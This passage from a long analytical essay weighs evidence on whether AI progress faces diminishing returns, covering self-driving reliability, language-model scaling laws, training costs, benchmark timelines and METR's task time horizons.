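| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 900 | 4 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 90 | 5 |

Returns diminish very steeply when measured by failures removed, but they can increase when measured by usefulness, because a taxi company can't dispense with drivers until the last row or so of the table. Karpathy's rule is far more encouraging than the ImageNet curve, on which a tenfold cut in errors would take a billion times more computing. The two measure different things, though, because Karpathy is counting engineering work of every kind, not just computing.

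His own experience loosely fits the rule. He had a flawless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. During his five years at Tesla, the team later got through "maybe three nines or two nines", and he says there are more to go.

California's records allow a rough check on whether each nine takes the same effort. Companies that test self-driving cars there report how often the safety driver has to take over. Google's project, now Waymo, reported one takeover per 1,200 miles or so in 2015, one per 5,100 in 2016, one per 11,000 in 2018 and one per 30,000 in 2020, a gain of about 1.4 nines in five years. In 2021, when Waymo did much more of its testing in San Francisco, the figure fell back to one per 8,000. Companies decide for themselves which takeovers count, so these numbers can't confirm that the effort per nine is constant. But they show that moving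 to a harder environment can undo years of apparent progress.

By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo analyzed 127 million driverless miles and found about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The remaining failures happened mostly in unusual situations. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do. In Austin its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and the school district reported new cases even after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them.

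It took more than a decade to get from an impressive ride to a large service, which still runs only where the company has chosen to offer it. Karpathy doesn't consider the problem solved. He takes self-driving to mean that people no longer need a licence, and he pointed out that remote staff still help the cars and that the business was probably losing money.

Patel objected that self-driving may be a misleading precedent. Much of that decade went into developing reliable perception and enough common sense to understand, say, a person waving traffic down a side road. General models now provide a good deal of this, so taking AI into a new occupation might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that they provide so much, because language models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

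I think the precedent applies best to work where one mistake does serious harm and nobody checks the result. Karpathy puts production software in that group, since one error can expose millions of people's personal data. A lawyer who asks for a first draft and then reads it can benefit from a system that works only 90% of the time.

### The scaling law for language models

For language models the return on computing power has a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes on web text and measured the loss of each. At every point in a text, a model gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.30, so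 a lower loss means better prediction. With the best choice of model size, they found

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

where *C* is the computing power that goes into training and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%.

| Increase in computing power | Loss, as a share of the original |
| --- | --- |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
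| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

Kaplan and colleagues say that a law of this form means diminishing returns. But it held over eight orders of magnitude of computing power, with no sign of a break, so a developer could at least predict fairly well how much a larger training run would lower the loss.

The law can't hold forever, because nobody can predict every next word and so the loss has a floor above zero. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 calculations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, over 20 times more, and later models kept improving.

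One reason is that the recipe changed. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model about five times larger and use only twice the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but less than a quarter of the data, for about the same computing power. They fitted a formula with a floor:

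*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.25 is what a better model could still remove. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss to 1.87, which is a reduction of only 4% in the total but 29% in the part above the floor.

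Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind data in 2024, they got 1.82 instead of 1.69. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), warns that different experiments give different slopes and that a scaling law is a local fit, not a universal theorem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that a popular formula for dividing computing power between model and data often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. The same study found scaling laws in small models that learned to predict random walks on a random network, even though that data contains no power laws. Smooth diminishing returns may therefore come more from how these models learn than from language.

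### How a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem runs to 1,000 tokens, of which ten determine whether it is right. If a better model has a 90% chance of getting each of those ten right, up from 50%, the average loss falls by only about 0.006, or 0.3% of Chinchilla's loss, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%.

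Kaplan and colleagues expected something like this. They compared the loss to an economy's total output, which grows smoothly and doesn't show which technologies are behind the growth. They also left open whether a lower loss would improve results on useful tasks. A lower loss doesn't guarantee this, since a model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting advertisements or football scores.

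Pessimists are right that each cut in loss takes much more compute than the last, but they can't infer from the scaling law that each gain in reasoning does too. The law also gives optimists no grounds to assume that the next tenfold increase in compute will reduce loss on the tokens that matter for reasoning.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

The scaling law assumes fixed methods, but better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI calculated in 2020 that matching the 2012 Toronto network on ImageNet took 44 times less computing power by 2019. For language models, a 2024 Epoch AI study estimated that the computing power needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012 (plausible range 5 to 14 months), which means it had fallen nearly threefold each year.

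These savings may not apply equally to all models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson, found that most of the saving in language models came from the switch to transformers and from rebalancing model size and data, both of which help large models much more than small ones. This is nearly the reverse of what Thompson and colleagues had suspected earlier, that better methods had helped systems behind the frontier more than those at it. If the later study is right, some of the progress in methods arrived only because developers were also spending more on computing.

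The price of using a model has fallen faster still. In March 2025 Epoch AI compared the cheapest models that could reach certain scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across the benchmarks. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, and developers may have tuned small models to well-known tests. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so someone has to pay for the large models first.

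### What has paid for the gains, and what could stop it

According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The table shows how much of the loss above the floor disappears in a year at this rate of growth, calculated with the DeepMind formula, first with unchanged methods and then with methods that triple the effectiveness of each unit of computing power every year.

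| Yearly growth in computing power | Unchanged methods | Improving methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 16% |
| 2 times | 10% | 24% |
| 4.5 times | 21% | 33% |

If computing power stopped growing but methods kept improving as fast, progress on this measure would fall to about half its recent rate. Methods might improve more slowly, though, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas and good ideas may get harder to find.

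El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that rising research spending already brings diminishing returns. He compares an increase in yearly spending from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Returns probably are diminishing, but this comparison is weak evidence because gains on any benchmark shrink as scores approach their ceiling. His other chart shows loss falling smoothly with no acceleration, but he calculated that line by putting the growth of computing power into a scaling law, so it could not have shown acceleration.

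Money is the most obvious limit. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million in 2022 and 2023. If costs keep rising at that rate, a run would cost about $46 billion in 2030 and about $3.7 trillion in 2035, more than a tenth of current annual US output. Spending has kept up so far. Tom's Hardware calculated in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year, not all of it for AI, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Two more years of such growth would bring the total to $2.3 trillion, which investors are unlikely to provide unless revenue also grows very quickly.

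The physical limits look a little further off. In 2024 Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, and would roughly continue the trend. Electricity and chips were the tightest constraints. The chip supply could limit growth gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year, so training runs that grow twice as fast take up a larger share of it every year, and they can't keep growing at that rate once they use all of it.

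Text may run out sooner. Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. They can reuse text, train on images and video, or have models generate training data. Generated data works best for tasks whose answers can be checked, and it leads to the type of training whose cost worries Toby Ord.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

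Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has written a series of essays on what AI progress costs. In a 2026 discussion of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He starts from the scaling law, which implies that halving a model's loss takes a million times more computing power. From 2024, developers got around this by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason and by letting them write much longer answers. Ord thinks both methods gave large gains at first because they started from almost nothing, and that both are now becoming expensive.

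Reinforcement learning yields little information for the computation it uses. A model learning to predict text gets feedback after every token, but one working on a mathematics problem may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. If it almost always fails, it learns even less per attempt, with an average of 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1%.

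Ord also compared two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with its first reasoning model, o1. On a competition mathematics test, a hundredfold increase in the amount of reinforcement learning raised the score about as much as a tenfold increase in the length of the answers. He combined this with estimates of how longer answers compare with larger models, and calculated that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

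The early increases in reinforcement learning needed little extra computing power because they started from a tiny share of the total. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI indicated in July 2025 that reinforcement learning had reached about half for its Grok 4. If Ord is right, the faster progress since 2024 was partly a one-off.

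His million-fold figure is the weakest part of the case. It rests on one model, one test and charts with no numbers on the computing axis. Developers have also had two years since then to improve their methods. And one bit of information about whether a solution works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of web pages. The budget arithmetic doesn't depend on any of this and is much harder to dispute.

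Ord is also concerned about the length of the answers. A developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for a long answer every time a model writes one. If most of the recent gains come from longer answers, as he argues, each new ability stays expensive to use.

Researchers at Epoch AI reply that this burden is real but short-lived, because later models reach the same result with fewer tokens and at a lower price per token. If the cost falls 40-fold in a year, a task that costs $4,000 this year will cost $100 next year. Cheaper answers also make reinforcement learning cheaper, since most of its cost comes from having the model write out attempts.

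The reply works well for abilities that already exist. It is weaker at the frontier, where developers tend to spend the savings on longer answers and larger training runs. If reinforcement learning takes half the computing budget, the next tenfold increase in it requires 5.5 times as much computing power in total. With spending growing by 77% a year, reaching that level through spending alone would take three years. Cheaper chips and more efficient training would shorten the wait, so a slowdown in 2027 is likely only if those improvements falter or spending grows much more slowly than it did in 2026.

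## Whether reasoning has come more slowly than perception did

If the easy gains come first, machines should take longer to learn to reason than they took to learn to recognise images, unless effort grows fast enough to make up the difference. But measured in years, machines went from their first scores to a human level on most well-known reasoning tests at least as quickly as they did on ImageNet. Progress sped up in 2024, when developers began to sell reasoning models. People now disagree about whether the faster pace will last and whether these tests measure the kind of reasoning that sceptics had in mind.

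### From first scores to a human level

In March 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original version of Chollet's grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, published a harder version in March 2025 and the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 a year later. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, most of them unpublished. Problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, can take a specialist weeks to solve.

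| Test | First scores | Human score | First machine score at that level | Time taken | Changes to the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (top-5 error) | 28.2%, 2010 | 5.1%, one trained person | 4.94%, February 2015 | 4 to 5 years | Some categories replaced before 2012 |
| MATH | 6.9%, March 2021 | 40%, a doctoral student | 50.3%, June 2022 | 15 months | None |
| MATH | 6.9%, March 2021 | 90%, an olympiad gold medallist | 94.8%, September 2024 | 3½ years | 500 of the 5,000 test problems |
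| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20%, May 2020 | about 60%, average person | 75.7%, December 2024 | 4½ years | Different hidden puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5%, March 2025 | about 60%, average person | 68.8%, February 2026 | 11 months | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 100% | Not reached: 62.7%, September 2026 | – | 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | None measured | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | 50 problems cut to a corrected 43 |

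The first ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), and the Tier 4 scores come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). The human scores are rough because Hendrycks and colleagues gave each person only 20 MATH problems, and the gold medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips. Some of the gain on ARC may be in perception rather than reasoning, since models often failed because they misread the grids.

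The time taken also depends on when someone wrote the test. Researchers had worked on computer vision for about fifty years before ImageNet, and programs were proving theorems in 1957. The ARC Prize Foundation built its later tests around the weaknesses of models that were already strong, so the 11 months for ARC-AGI-2 mostly reflect how fast developers can fix a known weakness. MATH is a fairer comparison because language models could solve almost none of it when it appeared. They took 3½ years to reach the gold medallist's score. Image recognition took four to five years from the first contest, or less than three from the Toronto network of 2012, so the two took about equally long.

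They are far from equal in effort. Training the Toronto network took roughly 5 × 10^17 calculations. Training GPT-4 took about 40 million times as many, and it still solved only about 42% of the MATH problems on a single attempt. That computation also went into translation, programming and everything else GPT-4 can do, so the total overstates how much was needed for mathematics. Still, the dates in the table don't disprove the pessimistic view that reasoning would be harder and would come slowly unless effort grew enormously.

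### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create MATH, arranged a forecasting competition with the company Hypermind in August 2021. The forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would have reached on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt compared their predictions with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
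| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising small photographs altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

This is close to a direct test of the pessimists' prediction, because the same people forecast progress on both kinds of task over the same ten months. They badly underestimated progress on MATH, underestimated it by less on MMLU, and were nearly right about the videos. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which was perceptual. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did.

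The size of the error on MATH depends on a single day, however. Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts closed. The best earlier result its developers reported was 6.9%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their longer-range forecasts are better evidence that they were too cautious. They expected about 52% by June 2025, but o1 reached 94.8% in September 2024.

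### Eight curves and four measures

Individual benchmarks are too short-lived to show whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore used four measures that cover several years of models:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon for software and research tasks;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including the hardest MATH problems, mock AIME papers and FrontierMath;
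- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. Here *y* is the score and *t* is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new constant pace |
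| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | A change of pace at some date |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | A slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, *p* > 1 | A rising pace, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
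| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | A score that becomes infinite at a finite date |

The measure uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line already means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. An exponential curve would mean that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always follow past data more closely, so the researchers compared the curves by how well they predicted data they had not seen. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, they chose the average error over the next six months as the main test. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether the ranking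 changed when they removed some observations.

The single line did worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described these three best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

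On WeirdML V2, the single line fitted best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on that setting. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

This is good evidence of a faster pace in mathematics and programming, but the three results are not independent, because the ECI already includes several of the tests in the mathematics index. Epoch AI also warns that the labels don't separate several changes that happened within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more computing power on each answer. The study doesn't establish accelerating returns in Kurzweil's sense, because its two straight lines describe a single change from one steady pace to another.

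### A steady line since September 2024

According to a later analysis by Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

The pace has hardly changed within the reasoning period. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year in both intervals. Progress should have sped up in the second interval if a feedback loop were strong enough to dominate it, and slowed if the gains from reinforcement learning were quickly exhausted.

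The same data give a rough size for the initial jump. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind its ordinary model V3, mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, has 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons, with an ECI of 144.8, and one that doesn't, with 139.0. In both cases the difference is about six points, or a year's progress at the older pace.

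### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a March 2025 paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). They timed people with relevant experience on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted the curve

*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

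where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. The slope *β* determines how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
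| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while later estimates are closer to four months. The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's January table, and a correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

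The time horizons measured for the latest models are the longest and also the least certain. In the new set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Timing people is expensive, because having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. If METR's estimates are too long, they inflate the latest models' horizons but hardly affect those of older models, which fail at long tasks anyway, and the error would look like acceleration.

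The intervals are also wide. The one for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR adds that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included, and it treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that task set.

A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, goes further and argues that the formula almost guarantees a steady exponential. This is partly right. If the tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each extra task a model solves multiplies its horizon by about the same factor, so solving more tasks at a steady rate produces exponential growth. But the formula doesn't determine how many more tasks each new model solves, and that number has to rise for the doubling time to shorten. The ECI, which uses a different method and many different tests, also sped up at about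 the same time.

### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still expect a slowdown. On this view, developers discovered in 2024 that reinforcement learning could greatly improve language models, and they have been making those improvements since. Once those run out, progress will return to its earlier pace or level off.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make this case mathematically in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. Later results have ruled out this simple version. This kind of S-curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so its ceiling would be about twice the horizon of mid-2025, or less than four hours, but Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. METR's newer tasks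 give somewhat longer horizons than those Ge and colleagues used, but the difference is far too small to explain this result.

Their main model has two parts. It treats a model's horizon as the product of what the base language model can do and what reasoning adds:

*h* = *γ*₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + *γ*₂ · *r*(*d*))

Here *d* is the release date, *b* and *r* are S-curves, and *r* counts only for reasoning models. In the fit, the inflection point is in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

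Kurzweil assumed that a new S-curve would take over whenever one levelled off, but Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the next one. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another passes its inflection point, and finally stops growing.

The theorem supports Ge and colleagues' expectation of a plateau better than it explains the recent past. The growth rate of a product of S-curves can only fall, so the theorem's simplified model cannot produce the speed-up of 2024. The fitted model can, because it switches reasoning on partway through. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same few models they had used to fit them, that their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that the assumption that the two abilities multiply needs more testing. They present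 the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a reliable forecast.

The forum analysis *METR Time Horizons* reaches a milder conclusion without a new model. It estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about threefold a year before. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027 because, much as Ord argues, reinforcement learning can't keep growing so fast once it takes a large share of the computing budget.

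Even if the speed-up is temporary, developers would keep the extra progress after it ends. Two years of doublings every 3.5 months, instead of every seven, make the horizon about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, which equals two extra years of progress at the old pace. According to the analysis, developers achieved the speed-up without increasing their computing power any faster than before, so the discovery of reinforcement learning for reasoning looks like a sudden improvement in returns. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, not from more research effort.

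Commenters on the forum found some early support for a slowdown in METR's 80% horizons, which seem to stall after GPT-4, rise steeply with the first reasoning models, and return to their earlier rate of growth after o3 in April 2025. The 50% horizons show no such clear change, and there are too few models, with error ranges too wide, to tell which trend is right.

### What would separate the two readings

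The ECI record should keep rising by about 14 points a year if the faster pace lasts. If the speed-up was a one-off, the rise should return to about 6 points a year once the gains from reinforcement learning run out. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167, so a year later the record would be about 173 at the slower pace or 181 at the faster one. The 90% interval for a recent leading model is about three points on either side, so a year or so of new models should be enough to show which pace is right.

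Time horizons are much less useful for this. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months and by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven. Those outcomes differ by a factor of about 2.4, while the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 13. The forecasts of METR and of Ge and colleagues therefore diverge at almost exactly the point where the original measure stopped being reliable. More long tasks with measured human times would help.

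So far the timing counts against the one-off reading. xAI indicated that reinforcement learning already used about half of the computing power for Grok 4 in July 2025, yet the record ECI score kept rising at the same pace over the following year. The reading could still be right if other companies started with a smaller share for reinforcement learning, or if rising budgets and better methods postponed the slowdown. It becomes harder to defend with each year that passes without a slowdown.

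It would also help if developers regularly tested the same base model with and without reinforcement learning. A gap that stayed near six points would suggest a single jump, while one that widened every year would suggest a continuing source of progress. Faster gains on tests like WeirdML V2 would show that the benefit was spreading beyond what developers train for.

Public models also give a delayed and incomplete picture. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public releases alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos, but its unreleased models rule this out. METR's study of Anthropic included those unreleased models. It estimated that the company's pace on easily checked tasks had roughly doubled, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

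### Tasks that a computer can check

Almost all the evidence for a faster pace comes from verifiable tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and so does a benchmark that researchers want to run cheaply on dozens of models. The kinds of task that are easiest to train on are therefore also the easiest to measure.

METR's original paper lists several ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses them as part of its case that the chart means very little. A program scores every answer, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The model never has to work with or compete against anyone else, it seldom has to manage a scarce resource, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong, because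 a model that can't finish a tidy eight-hour task is unlikely to finish an untidy one. But success on the tidy task doesn't show that a model could finish the untidy one.

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks without human help.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
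| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam stresses how low these figures are. He estimates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation from benchmarks gives values 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code can sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. After allowing for that, the extrapolated values are still three or four times longer.

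Naam also thinks that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecasts imply. The OpenAI figures only partly support this. Fitting METR's curve roughly to the four success rates puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much more likely to succeed at hard tasks but only a little more reliable on easy ones. This calculation assumes that the curve also holds for tasks well under two hours, which these data can't confirm.

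### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published on 20 November 2026. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, meaning decisions whose quality no program can score, such as which research direction to pursue.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, as its own researchers do, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

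According to the same report, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if the bar stands for competent work, since a test can be competently designed but unnecessary. It would help to know how many human proposals the same staff would find useful, because most ideas for new tests are probably not worth building, whether they come from people or models.

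A change from clearly below to borderline in one year is progress, but two verbal grades are not enough to establish a rate. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A researcher has to read and grade every answer, experts may disagree, and the value of a research idea may not become clear for years.

### Whether judgement is the reasoning that sceptics meant

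Dreyfus thought digital computers could never have a sense of what is essential. Judgement, such as choosing which of thousands of possible tests is worth building, comes close to that sense. But a model whose judgement goes from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year doesn't seem to have reached a permanent limit.

The match with other sceptics is weaker. Mitchell was concerned with the basic common sense that infants have, whereas designing evaluations for an AI laboratory is a specialist's job. Marcus has similar concerns about breadth. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that METR's chart covers only software tasks at a 50% success rate, and doubts that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its main plot points sensibly. This requires perception and an understanding of people, but few adults would call it deep reasoning.

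Another danger is defining deep reasoning as whatever machines still do badly. In 2021 competition mathematics was a standard example of deep reasoning, and even the researchers who built the MATH benchmark expected slow progress. A sceptic who now says that only judgement counts should say in advance which result on which judgement task would change their mind.

The lack of an automatic score is probably not the whole difficulty. METR tried six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where ideas can be tested by timing the training. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each model could spend up to $10,000, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500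 for each 1%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original.

So a model can struggle to find a good idea even when checking one is easy. In competition mathematics, someone has already chosen a problem that has an answer and can be solved in a few hours. Most of the obvious improvements in the speedrun had already been made, and the human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Pessimists can fairly claim that this open-ended search is closer to what they meant by general reasoning than MATH was. Their original argument also plausibly explains the difficulty, since nobody has millions of scored examples of good research decisions. People learn to make such decisions from far fewer examples, so by Chollet's definition the machines' remaining lack of general intelligence should be easiest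 to see here.

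## How the choice of measure changes the answer

A steady series of improvements can look like a slowdown on one chart and an acceleration on another. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number of steps a system completes half the time is

*n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*)

Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% therefore lengthens the task from about 69 steps to about 693. When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The table shows an imaginary system that halves its error rate every year.

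| Year | Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Score on a test of 100-step tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96% | 17 | 2% |
| 1 | 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 4 | 99.75% | 277 | 78% |
| 5 | 99.875% | 554 | 88% |

Accuracy per step rises by 2 points, then 1, then half a point, which looks like diminishing returns, but the length of task the system can complete doubles every year. The score on 100-step tasks rises faster and faster until about year 3, then more slowly. Someone looking only at that score would report an acceleration in year 2 and a slowdown in year 5.

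Returns on computing power can diminish steeply even when progress compounds. On the ImageNet curve, halving the errors took about 512 times as much computing power, so a system on the same curve would need about 512 times as much for every doubling of task length.

### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy may justify continued spending on larger models. The paper also tests how many steps a model can carry out when it needs no plan and no outside knowledge. Each model received a list of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

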